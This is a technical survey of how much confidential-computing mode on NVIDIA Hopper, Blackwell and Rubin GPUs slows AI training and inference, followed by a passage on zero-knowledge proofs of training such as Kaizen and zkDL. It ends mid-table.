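NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a post from July 2026, gives results for inference but not for training. The tests ran Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across fourteen combinations of load and prompt length, with an average drop of 3.9%. NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance in the subtitle, a level reached in two of the fourteen combinations.

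These tests used the serving program SGLang, with changes that NVIDIA helped develop for confidential mode. The unprotected baseline also ran without *enable-symm-mem*, an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. If that option would have made the baseline faster, the reported losses are too low for a user who normally turns it on. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page lists another performance post, from September 2026, which is also about inference.

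The emulation by Lee and colleagues is still the only academic measurement of training on several GPUs. All published training results with the real drivers come from sellers of the service.

In a third vendor study, *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a B300 at Phala and found that large matrix products ran at 1,570 trillion operations per second in confidential mode and 1,574 trillion without it. The arithmetic in a training step should therefore take about the same time in either mode. They did not compare the links between GPUs in the two modes.

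### Launches cost more when a server uses several GPUs

On a single B200, confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each kernel launch. With all eight GPUs in one confidential machine, Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch, roughly twice the single-GPU figure. Verma and Drean saw a similar jump on the B300 when they went from one GPU to two. A launch took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4 when the CPU sent launches in a stream, and 55 instead of 14 when it waited for each result. Hopper showed no such jump. Verma and Drean could not find the reason, but most of the extra time went into preparation before the encryption began.

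At 26 microseconds each, the CPU can start about 38,000 kernels per second. Whether this slows training depends on how long the kernels run. Suppose a step consists of 10,000 equal kernels and the CPU can send launches ahead of time:

| Time the GPU needs per kernel | Step without confidential mode | Step with confidential mode | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | 0.50 s | 0.50 s | 1.00 |
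| 20 µs | 0.20 s | 0.26 s | 1.30 |
| 12.5 µs | 0.125 s | 0.26 s | 2.08 |

In the top row, the GPU is always busy, so the slower launches add no time. In the other two rows, it finishes each kernel before the next launch arrives. A smaller batch makes most kernels shorter, so the same model on the same server can have almost no launch overhead at a large batch size and high overhead at a small one. Real training steps mix long and short kernels, so the overhead changes more gradually than in this example.

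Confidential mode can also prevent an overlap between kernels that some libraries rely on. CUDA's programmatic dependent launch lets one kernel begin its preparation before the previous one has finished. According to NVIDIA's operations guide (2025), this overlap does not occur in confidential mode unless the program uses CUDA graphs.

### Why LoRA loses more

Verma and Drean attribute the LoRA results to the smaller amount of arithmetic in each step. Confidential mode adds time to launches, copies and exchanges. LoRA skips much of the arithmetic but still needs most of those operations, so the added time is a larger share of the step.

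The operation counts give a rough test of this. LoRA needs about 4 operations per parameter and token where full training needs 6, so its step should take about two-thirds as long if arithmetic dominates. If confidential mode adds the same number of seconds to both, the percentage should be 1.5 times as high with LoRA:

| Model | Added time, all weights | Expected for LoRA | Measured for LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
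| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 33% | 48% |

The reduced arithmetic accounts for nearly all of the difference for Llama but less than half for Gemma. This comparison assumes that the full and LoRA recipes use the same batch, which the post does not state.

Kernel launches may account for some of the rest, because LoRA adds very short kernels. In Llama 3.3 70B, multiplying 4,096 tokens by a frozen 8,192-by-8,192 matrix takes about 350 microseconds at the speed Yin and Wang measured. Multiplying the same tokens by a LoRA matrix of rank 16 takes perhaps 10 microseconds, mostly to read the input from memory. On a confidential B300, the CPU takes longer than that to launch the kernel. A few such kernels between large ones cause no delay, but with short inputs the large multiplications also take less time, and the GPU starts to sit idle between launches.

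LoRA reduces the traffic between GPUs because they do not have to exchange gradients for frozen weights. Its overhead is higher despite this, which suggests that launches and other fixed delays matter more in these runs than the volume of gradient data.

### What an exchange between GPUs costs

Asad and Grunseid timed exchanges between four B200s with and without encrypted NVLink:

| Operation | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Change |
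|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the GPU's copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Read by the GPU's computing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | +10.8 µs |

The changes for the two collectives are calculated from the bandwidths in the paper, but the paper labels both changes as −10% and does not explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters because Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training overhead to these collectives.

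They attribute the slowdown mainly to encryption lowering the bandwidth, which slows a job in proportion to the time it spends exchanging data. Verma and Drean give more weight to a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange, whatever its size. They do not attribute this delay to encryption, because Hopper has nearly the same delay with unencrypted links. Large transfers lose 11% of their bandwidth on Blackwell and 6% on Hopper, so encryption may not account for all of the Blackwell loss either.

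The two studies' measurements agree. A small write took 10.8 microseconds longer in one study, and a small exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer in the other. On large transfers, Verma and Drean's 11% figure matches the copy-engine figures in Asad and Grunseid's tests. The two explanations apply to exchanges of different sizes. An all-reduce at 156 instead of 185 gigabytes per second takes about 1 microsecond longer per megabyte, so a fixed delay of 12 microseconds adds more time than the lower bandwidth does below about 12 megabytes, and less above that.

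When a model with a hidden size of 8,192 generates a single token, each all-reduce carries 16 kilobytes, and nearly all the added time comes from the fixed delay. When the same model trains on 4,096 tokens at once, each all-reduce carries 67 megabytes. The lower bandwidth then adds about 67 microseconds, and the fixed delay adds only 12. The overhead of training with large batches should therefore depend mostly on the number of bytes sent, as Asad and Grunseid argue, while the overhead of inference and of training with small batches should depend mostly on the number of exchanges.

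Confidential mode also rules out a faster form of all-reduce, in which NVSwitch, the chip that connects the GPUs in a server, adds up the data itself. Each GPU then sends its values once and receives the finished sum. In a ring of eight GPUs, each one sends 1.75 times as much data and does the additions on its own cores. Blackwell's confidential mode treats the switch as untrusted, so the switch receives only encrypted data, which it cannot add. The multicast programming interface for this feature is unavailable, and all-reduces fall back to exchanges between pairs of GPUs.

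Verma and Drean write that Hopper keeps multicast because its switch is inside the trusted area, and they give this as one reason Blackwell has higher overhead. But according to NVIDIA's operations guide, multicast calls also return a "not supported" error in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. A later driver may have changed this. If the guide is still right, the loss of multicast cannot explain why Blackwell has higher overhead than Hopper.

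Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, so someone attesting a training run no longer has to trust the gradient traffic, as they did on Hopper, but they still have to place some trust in the operator. Yin and Wang note that the host's Fabric Manager software programs the switches and controls which GPUs can communicate. The confidential machine can check that its GPUs and links are working, but it cannot obtain a signed statement about this software or the routes it has set.

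### Whether encryption can explain the training results

Asad and Grunseid conclude that the training overhead comes entirely from encrypted collectives. Their published numbers allow a check.

If encryption slows each all-reduce by 18.6% (the ratio of 185 to 156) and nothing else changes, a 13.3% longer step means that the GPUs spent 71% of the original step waiting for all-reduces. That share is too high, because the matrix products alone would take about 40% of the step, leaving at most 60% for all-reduces. The 40% estimate assumes that a B200 multiplies large matrices about as fast as Yin and Wang's B300, since each GPU in this run averaged 627 trillion operations per second, about 40% of the B300's rate. Using the 18% loss for reads by the computing cores instead lowers the required share to 60%, which only just fits. Using the 10% loss given in the paper's label raises it to more than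 the whole step.

Lost bandwidth cannot fully explain the slowdown in the FP8 run. Its step took 24% longer, but a 16% loss of bandwidth can lengthen a step by at most 19%, even if the step consists entirely of all-reduces, and an 18% loss by at most 22%. Asad and Grunseid state this limit in their discussion of inference, where they point out that the time spent exchanging data cannot exceed the whole step.

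The paper's explanation for the FP8 result is that 8-bit numbers shorten the arithmetic but not the data exchanges between GPUs, so the exchanges make up more of a shorter step. But even without confidential mode, the FP8 step took longer than the BF16 step, at 14.5 seconds against 13.95. Confidential mode added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 to the BF16 step. If the GPUs exchanged the same data in both runs, the added time should have been about the same.

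The likely cause is additional small operations. The run used "delayed scaling", which records the largest recent values in each matrix and uses them to fit new values into 8 bits. This requires extra kernels, and the GPUs usually have to share the recorded maxima. Each step involves little data but incurs the full delay of a kernel launch or an exchange between GPUs.

The bandwidth tests used four GPUs and the training runs used eight, so the bandwidth loss during training may be larger, particularly if the switch did the additions in the unprotected runs. Asad and Grunseid also report the same GPU utilization in both modes, which is evidence against long idle periods between launches. Exchanges between GPUs are therefore probably the main source of overhead in the BF16 run, but fixed delays and the loss of multicast may contribute as much as encryption.

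### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used the same driver release, 595.71.05, so the driver is not the reason. Both also turned on the GPU's confidential mode and Intel's memory encryption together, so neither left out part of the protection.

Batch size is a more likely reason. Asad and Grunseid do not state theirs, but it can be estimated from their throughput. Eight GPUs at 627 trillion operations per second complete about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations in 13.95 seconds, enough for about 280,000 tokens at six operations per parameter and token. Verma and Drean name the recipe files they used but publish neither batch sizes nor step times. The Llama recipes have "squad" in their names, after a reading-comprehension dataset with short passages. Unless the recipe packs many passages together, each step involves much less arithmetic than Asad and Grunseid's.

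The number of kernel launches probably differs too. Megatron-core and Transformer Engine combine several operations into one kernel wherever they can. NeMo AutoModel runs models from the general-purpose Transformers library, which tends to launch a larger number of smaller kernels. Because each launch takes 26 to 31 microseconds in confidential mode, any extra launches add more time there than outside it.

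How a job is split affects how much data the GPUs exchange. With tensor parallelism, the traffic grows with the number of tokens, so a larger batch does not reduce its share of the step. This may be why Asad and Grunseid's overhead was similar for steps of 2 and 14 seconds, though the two runs used different models and kinds of parallelism. Verma and Drean do not state how their recipes split the models. Some splitting was necessary, because training all 70 billion weights takes about 1.1 terabytes of memory at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, and one B300 has less than 0.3 terabytes. A common method spreads the weights over all GPUs and gathers each layer as needed. That traffic is the same for any batch size, so the percentage overhead is higher for small batches.

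Nobody has yet run one model with both software stacks, or one stack at several batch sizes, on the same server, so 13% and 27% are best read as results for particular configurations. The 13% figure is probably closer to the overhead of large-scale pretraining, which uses large batches and highly optimized software.

### What better software can remove

The evidence that software can reduce the overhead comes from inference. On a B300, Yin and Wang found the same blocking copies that had slowed Asad and Grunseid's serving tests. In one test, 1,138 small copies that each set up new memory took 44 times as long as usual and accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost.

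A single setting that stops the serving program from overlapping these copies recovered 57% of the lost throughput. A patch of about 30 lines, which moved the waiting to another thread, recovered up to 92% under heavy load. Yin and Wang are cautious about the 92% figure because they lost access to the server before they could repeat the test.

With patched software, the overhead of confidential computing on several GPUs depends on how much data the GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model of 229 billion parameters, with an overhead of about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. The four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so much of the traffic in the larger setup was avoidable. Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s without such patches and found that the time between tokens rose by 49% to 118%.

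No published test compares training before and after similar changes. The copying patch should help less than in serving, because a training program does not have to read a result back for every token. It may still help where the program loads the next batch in the background or reads the loss after every step. CUDA graphs should reduce launch overhead, as they do in inference.

Confidential mode could also make a training library choose slow kernels without anyone noticing. Some libraries time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, but they normally use the event timers that confidential mode makes unreliable. Asad and Grunseid had to switch to a different clock for serving, as did NVIDIA.

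Confidential mode also slows checkpointing, which the step times in the two studies do not reflect. With weights and optimizer state at about 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is close to 1 terabyte. Yin and Wang measured copies from a B300 to the CPU at 12 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 57 without it. If all eight GPUs copy at these rates and storage keeps up, a checkpoint takes about 10 seconds instead of 2. Saving one every half hour would therefore add less than 0.5% to the running time. A developer who wants to record hashes every few steps in an attested log would need to compute them on the GPU or accept a much higher overhead.

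Asad and Grunseid attribute the remaining overhead of eight-GPU training to hardware and say software cannot remove it. Verma and Drean divide it into three parts. They expect NVIDIA to fix the slow launches, regard the fixed delay per exchange as hard to reduce because it arises in firmware, and consider the loss of multicast structural. Their division fits the evidence better, since the FP8 result exceeds what encrypted links can account for. Even the hardware-dependent part varies with the developer's choices, such as how to split the model and how much data to send per exchange.

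*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a planned move to TDISP, a standard under which the GPU becomes part of the confidential machine and the PCIe hardware encrypts the traffic. This removes the need for bounce buffers, but the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet have the hardware and driver support. TDISP would speed up copies between CPU and GPU, and possibly launches, but exchanges over NVLink would still use encrypted links and a switch that cannot add up the gradients.

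## The largest confidential training jobs, and the step from one server to a cluster

The largest publicly reported training job in confidential mode is the post-training of Kimi K2-Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. No step time or overhead for it seems to be public. The largest model with a published overhead is Llama 3.3 70B, trained on eight GPUs in one server. Nobody appears to have published a confidential training run on several servers, or a complete confidential pretraining run of any size. Current Blackwell servers are poorly suited to multi-server runs because in confidential mode a network card cannot read GPU memory directly.

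### The Kimi K2-Thinking job

Verma and Drean mention the job only in a list of workloads whose overhead Tinfoil measured with partners over the previous year. The partner for this job was Workshop Labs, and the job used several Hopper GPUs. Verma and Drean don't give the number of GPUs, the training method, the number of steps or the overhead.

In a Hacker News thread, a Workshop Labs staff member posting as addiefoote8 wrote that the team built its training software for the same model on an existing framework, PrimeRL, adding support for Kimi and for placing experts on different GPUs. Together with other optimizations, these changes raised the speed from 125 to 6,660 tokens per second on one server with eight H200s. Nobody in the thread mentions confidential mode, so the figure may come from runs without it.

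If the confidential job also ran on a single server, it almost certainly trained adapters such as LoRA rather than all the weights. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. Full training at the usual 16 bytes per parameter would need 16 terabytes, and even the frozen weights take 2 terabytes at 16 bits, so they would have to be compressed. Fireworks AI, which sells a training service without confidential mode, uses eight B300s for LoRA on the similar Kimi K2.5 and 64 B200s for full training.

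Kimi K2-Thinking also takes less computation than its trillion parameters suggest, because it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 operations per parameter per token, 6,660 tokens per second is about 0.85 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole server. The 41-billion-parameter dense model that Asad and Grunseid trained in confidential mode on eight B200s ran at 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about five times as many.

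Full training needs more than one server well before a model reaches a trillion parameters. Eight B300s have roughly 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for about 140 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, before counting activations. The limit can be lower in practice. Fireworks AI lists one server of eight B200s for Llama 3.3 70B, but 16 B200s for the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super.

A developer can postpone adding a second server by keeping the optimizer state in CPU memory. Each training step then has to copy the gradients to the CPU and the new weights back to the GPU. For a 200-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients and weights, this is 800 gigabytes per step. In confidential mode, with eight GPUs each transferring 10 gigabytes per second, the copies take about 10 seconds. Without it, the same link reaches about 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, and the copies take about 2 seconds.

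### Why data takes a detour between servers

In an ordinary cluster, GPUs in different servers exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). The network card in one server reads from a GPU's memory, and the card in the other server writes the data into the second GPU's memory, without either CPU handling it. Confidential mode blocks this on the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, because the network card is outside the trusted area and letting it read GPU memory would expose the plaintext.

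The data has to go from GPU to CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and from there to the second GPU. If the developer also protects the network traffic, a block of gradients passes through these steps:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the block and places it in a bounce buffer, from which its CPU decrypts it into the confidential virtual machine.
2. The CPU encrypts the block again with a key it shares with the other server, and puts it in unprotected memory where the network card can read it.
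3. The other server's CPU decrypts the block and encrypts it once more, this time for its own GPU.
4. The receiving GPU fetches the block and decrypts it.

The servers must encrypt the traffic between them if the purpose is to convince outsiders. Otherwise, whoever controls the network could change gradients in transit, and the signed reports from both servers would still look correct.

The slowest part is probably the link between each CPU and GPU, which is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second. Each GPU has one core encrypting its traffic, which could handle at most 13.9 gigabytes per second. Eight GPUs use eight cores and can together reach about 80 gigabytes per second. The network encryption can use other cores.

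The 10 gigabytes per second covers only this part of the route, and the whole route between servers could be slower.

### An estimate for a model the size of Llama 3 405B

Meta's published layout for Llama 3 405B is a realistic case for estimating the detour's overhead. In the main configuration, Meta used 16,384 H100s. It split each large matrix over 8 GPUs and the layers over 16 groups, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Meta trained 128 such copies in parallel. Each GPU held 405 billion / 128, or about 3.2 billion, parameters.

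After each step, GPUs that hold the same part of the model in different copies must combine their gradients and share the updated weights. With 32-bit gradients and 16-bit weights, the data comes to 6 bytes per parameter, or about 19 gigabytes per GPU. A 400-gigabit network card moves this in 0.4 seconds at its full speed of 50 gigabytes per second, and in 1.9 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second.

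The step itself takes about 6 seconds. It covers some 16 million tokens, which require 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the cluster sustained about 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU. If none of the exchange overlaps with computation, the detour therefore makes the step about 25% longer. The result depends heavily on the speed of the link, for which the published measurements differ:

| Assumed path | Speed per GPU | Time to exchange 19 GB | Added step time |
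|---|---|---|---|
| Direct network access, no confidential mode | 50 GB/s | 0.4 s | none |
| Ordinary copies on a B300 (Verma and Drean) | 15 GB/s | 1.3 s | 15% |
| Large copies on a B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 10 GB/s | 1.9 s | 25% |
| The same, with both directions sharing one core | 5 GB/s each way | 3.8 s | 57% |
| Slower copy test on a B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 3.5 GB/s | 5.4 s | 84% |

The fourth row matters because each GPU sends and receives about 19 gigabytes at the same time, and the two directions probably compete for the same core. Asad and Grunseid don't explain why one copy test reached 10 gigabytes per second and another only 3.5.

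If the whole exchange overlapped with the backward pass and the next forward pass, even 3.8 seconds would fit into a 6-second step, and the detour would add no time. In practice, overlap is limited because each GPU first sums the gradients of 16 sequences, and the sums are complete only near the end of the backward pass.

Traffic between groups of layers is smaller. If each GPU sends an eighth of the activations, a step moves about 1 gigabyte per GPU forward and backward, which takes 0.1 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. This traffic could still slow training more than its volume suggests, because the next group of layers cannot start until the data arrives. The estimate also leaves out the 11% to 48% overhead that confidential mode added inside a single server.

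Another weakness is that the estimate combines an H100 step with a B200 link. B200s running at 600 trillion operations per second would finish the same step in about 4 seconds. Networks have also become faster. NVIDIA lists 800 gigabits per second per GPU for its Blackwell network cards, and at that speed the direct exchange would take 0.2 seconds. With the same encrypted link, the detour would still take 1.9 seconds, so the added time would rise from 25% to about 40% of the step.

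Mixture-of-experts models would probably slow down more, because every expert's gradients have to cross the network while each token needs arithmetic in only a few experts. Suppose 2,048 B200s train 16 copies of a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Each GPU holds about 8 billion parameters and exchanges about 45 gigabytes per step. At 550 trillion operations per second per GPU, the arithmetic for 16 million tokens takes less than 3 seconds. The exchange takes 0.9 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second and 4.5 seconds at 10, so if it didn't overlap with the arithmetic, the step would take about twice as long at the lower speed. If experts for the same token were on different servers, the token's data would also have to take the detour, twice in each mixture-of-experts layer.

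A developer could cut the Llama traffic from 19 to about 13 gigabytes by exchanging gradients at 16 bits instead of 32. Doubling the batch would spread the same traffic over twice as much computation. Both changes can affect how well the model learns.

Attestation becomes more complicated too. The Llama cluster would have 2,048 eight-GPU servers, and each would need a signed report from its CPU and one from every GPU, more than 18,000 in total. The servers also have to check one another before they share encryption keys, or an unverified machine could join the run and contribute gradients from undisclosed data. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start of a confidential machine. These steps add a small one-time delay on a single server, but a large cluster has to repeat them whenever a failed server is replaced.

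### Giving the network card direct access

The most direct remedy is to bring the network card into the trusted area. TDISP, the standard that would remove the GPU's bounce buffers, also covers network cards. The confidential machine first checks the device's signed identity and firmware, then gives it direct access to private memory. Vendors also call this approach TEE-I/O.

Asad and Grunseid say that GPUDirect RDMA can work again inside the trusted area if the GPU and the network card both support TDISP. If the hardware encrypts at the full speed of the link, the Llama exchange would go back to roughly 0.4 seconds. They could not measure this, and in June 2026 Verma and Drean wrote that TEE-I/O still needed wider support, for example in the Linux kernel.

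TDISP protects the connection between the network card and the rest of the server, but not the cable between two servers. The card would have to encrypt outgoing data itself, at hundreds of gigabits per second. An outsider checking the run would have to verify the identity and firmware of every network card, as well as those of the CPUs and GPUs.

### Confidential mode across a rack

NVIDIA's other approach is to make the protected machine larger. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 36 CPUs and 72 Rubin GPUs, with all the GPUs connected by NVLink. NVIDIA claims confidential computing extends across the whole rack. StorageReview, a trade publication, reported at the launch in January 2026 that the NVL72 was the first rack-scale platform to offer this and that it encrypts data on every bus.

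NVIDIA says the rack is in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, but that does not mean any of them has trained a model on a whole rack in confidential mode. The claims about the rack and its adoption are NVIDIA's statements or reports of them, whereas the figures for eight-GPU servers come from timed runs.

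A confidential rack would raise the size limit to about 1.3 trillion parameters. Its 72 GPUs, with 288 gigabytes each, have about 20.7 terabytes of memory, and each parameter takes 16 bytes, again before activations. Full training of a model the size of Kimi K2-Thinking could just about fit in one protected system, without any gradients crossing a network. Its speed is harder to predict, because NVIDIA advertises NVLink switches that add up data for the GPUs, but confidential mode may rule this out on Rubin, as it does on Blackwell.

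A frontier run needs many racks, so the same network problem arises between racks. If one copy of Llama 3 405B occupies a single rack, each GPU holds 5.6 billion parameters and has to exchange about 34 gigabytes with other racks in each step. This is more than the 19 gigabytes in Meta's layout because fewer GPUs share a copy. NVIDIA specifies 1.6 terabits per second per GPU for the network beyond the rack, which would move the data in 0.17 seconds. Reaching that speed in confidential mode requires network cards that can read GPU memory directly and encrypt what they send.

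Tech Edition reports NVIDIA's claim that its DOCA networking software can encrypt traffic end to end at up to 800 gigabits per second, half the advertised network speed of one Rubin GPU. Encrypting traffic quickly does not by itself give a network card access to a confidential GPU's memory. The B200's figure of 10 gigabytes per second may not apply to Vera Rubin, because Vera Rubin connects its CPUs and GPUs through NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe.

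NVIDIA has also announced "Confidential Bare Metal", which NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes as a way for frontier model developers to use infrastructure around the world securely. Its stated purpose is to protect models and data on cloud and company infrastructure, so how useful it is for proving claims about a developer's own training run depends on what its attestation covers.

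## Proving every training step of ten-million-parameter networks: Kaizen and zkDL

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require outsiders to trust a chip manufacturer or the seals on a server room, but so far it works only for much smaller models. The published systems that prove whole training steps that update every weight have handled networks of about 10 to 12 million parameters. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model with a published training overhead in confidential mode, is nearly 6,000 times the size of the largest of these networks.

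Most of the evidence on overhead comes from two systems. Kaizen (2024) takes 15 minutes to prove one step on a batch of 16 images, and its proof stays the same size however long the training lasts. zkDL (2023) takes less than a second per step, but it covers a simpler type of network, runs on a GPU, and reaches that speed only when it proves 16 or more steps together.

### The starting point: a model with about a thousand weights

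In 2023, Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of input features. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so the model had only about a thousand weights.

*zkDL* describes their method as building on "MPC-in-the-head". The prover simulates a computation shared among several imaginary parties and commits to a record of what each party saw. The verifier then picks some parties at random and inspects their records. Cheating leaves an inconsistency somewhere in the records, and with enough repetitions the verifier is very likely to find it.

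Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) report in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that proving one training pass takes 72 seconds and 350 megabytes. The 72 seconds may exclude the protocol's preparatory phases, which do not depend on the model. If the pass covered every record, the training itself needed about 10⁹ operations, which gives a proving rate of roughly 1.5 × 10⁷ operations per second.

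Srivastava and colleagues add that clients are unlikely to outsource the training of such simple models. A proof is more useful for a neural network with many layers, where it must also cover the backward pass.

### How Kaizen proves one step

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested Kaizen on VGG-11, an image classifier. Most of its layers are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image, and the last ones are fully connected, which means that every input affects every output. For a fully connected layer with inputs A and weights W, one training step computes:

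Z = A × W

G_A = G_Z × Wᵀ

G_W = Aᵀ × G_Z

W_new = W − η × G_W

Z is the layer's output before the non-linear function, and G_Z, G_A and G_W are the gradients of the loss with respect to Z, A and W. ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Convolutions fit the same pattern. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) points out that a convolution's backward pass can itself be written as a convolution with different inputs.

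Kaizen checks these equations with a chain of sumchecks, called a GKR-style proof after the initials of its inventors. Each sumcheck reduces a claim about the product A × W to claims about one value derived from A and one derived from W. The prover has committed to the weights, so it can settle the claim about W by opening that commitment. A is the previous layer's output, so the next sumcheck starts from the claim about A. The chain continues back through the network to the training images, which the prover has also committed to.

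This saves work because the prover doesn't need a separate commitment to every matrix product. Non-linear functions still need some committed helper values, such as the bits that show whether a number is negative. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey whose current version covers Kaizen, describes Kaizen as following existing methods for both linear and non-linear operations. Kaizen's larger advance is probably how it links the training steps.

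### How the proofs of many steps become one

If the prover sends a separate proof for each step, the verifier of a run of 100,000 steps has 100,000 proofs to check.

Kaizen uses recursion instead, in which each new proof also covers the one before it. Let Wᵢ be the weights after step i, cᵢ the commitment to them and πᵢ the proof. With πᵢ, the prover shows that it knows weights, a batch of data and an earlier proof for which three conditions hold:

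1. One gradient step on a batch from the committed dataset turns Wᵢ₋₁ into Wᵢ.
2. The commitments cᵢ₋₁ and cᵢ match these two sets of weights.
3. The verifier's program would accept πᵢ₋₁ as a proof of all the steps up to Wᵢ₋₁.

Because of the third condition, a valid π₁₀₀₀ proves that step 1,000 was computed correctly and that π₉₉₉ is valid. A valid π₉₉₉ proves the same about step 999 and π₉₉₈, and so on back to the starting weights, so the verifier only has to check the last proof. The developer can also stop training when the model is good enough, without fixing the number of steps in advance.

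However, the prover must also translate the verifier's checks into field arithmetic and prove them. Checking the openings of commitments this way would take a lot of computation, so Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed commitments whose openings the prover can combine. General-purpose recursive systems such as Nova and Halo could also chain training steps, but they require the entire gradient step to be expressed as a very long list of simple equations, in a format called R1CS. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 24 times faster than such generic recursion.

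In a simple chain, the prover cannot finish πᵢ before it has πᵢ₋₁. The latest version of the paper also evaluates a tree, in which the prover merges proofs in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. Combining 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. If the developer trains first and saves the weights after each step, many machines can prove different steps at the same time, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation.

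### Fifteen minutes for sixteen images

The first version of *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, from February 2024, gave a longer proving time and a larger advantage over generic recursion than the latest version, from July 2024:

| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time per step | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Verification time | 103 ms | 130 ms |
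| Speed advantage over generic recursion | 43 times | 24 times |
| Memory advantage over generic recursion | at least 224 times | 27 times |

Kaizen became faster between the versions, but its memory advantage over generic systems fell to about an eighth of the original claim, probably because the comparison was corrected. The revision notes mention new calculations of the R1CS size, which determines how much memory the generic systems would need. The memory advantage is a ratio, so it does not show how many gigabytes a Kaizen prover needs.

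Srivastava and colleagues describe the result in Kaizen's first version as one training step on a single batch, for a simplified VGG-11 whose exact architecture the paper did not give. The original VGG-11 has about 133 million parameters, most of them in three large fully connected layers. A common reduced version for 32-by-32-pixel images has 9.2 million, which is consistent with Kaizen's figure of 10 million.

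CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, has 50,000 training images. One pass through them takes 3,125 steps of 16 images each, so proving one pass would take about 33 days at 15 minutes per step. Image classifiers often train for 100 passes or more, and proving 100 passes would take one prover about nine years.

The network's size and the proving time allow an estimate of the proving rate. The reduced VGG-11 needs about 153 million multiplications and as many additions for the forward pass on one image. The whole step takes three times as many operations as the forward pass, and the batch has 16 images:

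153 million × 2 × 3 × 16 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations

Dividing the total number of operations by 900 seconds gives a proving rate of about 1.6 × 10⁷ operations per second. The usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per example would give a total about sixteen times too low here, because a convolution applies the same weight at many positions in an image.

The slowdown factor depends on the machine that runs the plain step. The speeds in this table are assumptions, chosen as round numbers:

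| Machine for the plain step | Time for the plain step | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|
| CPU sustaining 10¹¹ operations per second | 150 ms | 6,000 |
| GPU that needs 5 ms because the batch is too small to keep it busy | 5 ms | 180,000 |
| GPU sustaining 10¹³ operations per second | 1.5 ms | 600,000 |

Kaizen's prover runs on a CPU, so the first row is the fairer measure of the proof system. The GPU rows are closer to the overhead a developer would experience, since developers would train on GPUs. All three factors would change if Kaizen's simplified network needed much more or less arithmetic than the standard reduced version.

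### How zkDL proves a thousand steps together

zkDL, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, proves the training of a network with only fully connected layers. It has eight hidden layers of 1,024 units each and takes CIFAR-10 images as input, which makes about 10.5 million parameters. The tests ran on one A100 GPU, with 32-bit fixed-point numbers in training and an elliptic-curve commitment scheme.

The method depends on an unusual treatment of ReLU. Instead of looking up each value in a table, the prover commits to all the bits of every ReLU input. In four bits, for example, −3 is 1101, because −8 + 4 + 1 = −3. The leading bit, s, is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise, and it settles both passes:

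ReLU output = (1 − s) × ReLU input

gradient of the input = (1 − s) × gradient of the output

For −3, s is 1, so both the output and the gradient are 0. The prover must also show that every committed bit b is 0 or 1, by proving that b × (b − 1) = 0. The real protocol also includes the rounding of fixed-point numbers and needs a committed set of bits for the gradients.

Because these commitments fix the values between layers, the prover doesn't have to go through the network in order, as it does in a GKR-style chain. It can prove a layer from step 1 alongside a layer from step 900. zkDL therefore stacks matrices of the same shape and runs one sumcheck over the whole stack. Seven of the network's weight matrices are 1,024 by 1,024, and the forward pass uses them in 7,168 products over 1,024 steps. A sumcheck over all these products takes only 13 more rounds than a sumcheck over one.

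The prover still has to process every number in the stack, so the total work does not shrink much. The gain comes from giving the GPU large operations that it can run in parallel. With a batch of 64 images, the averages per step were:

| Steps in one proof | Proving time | Verification time | Size of commitments |
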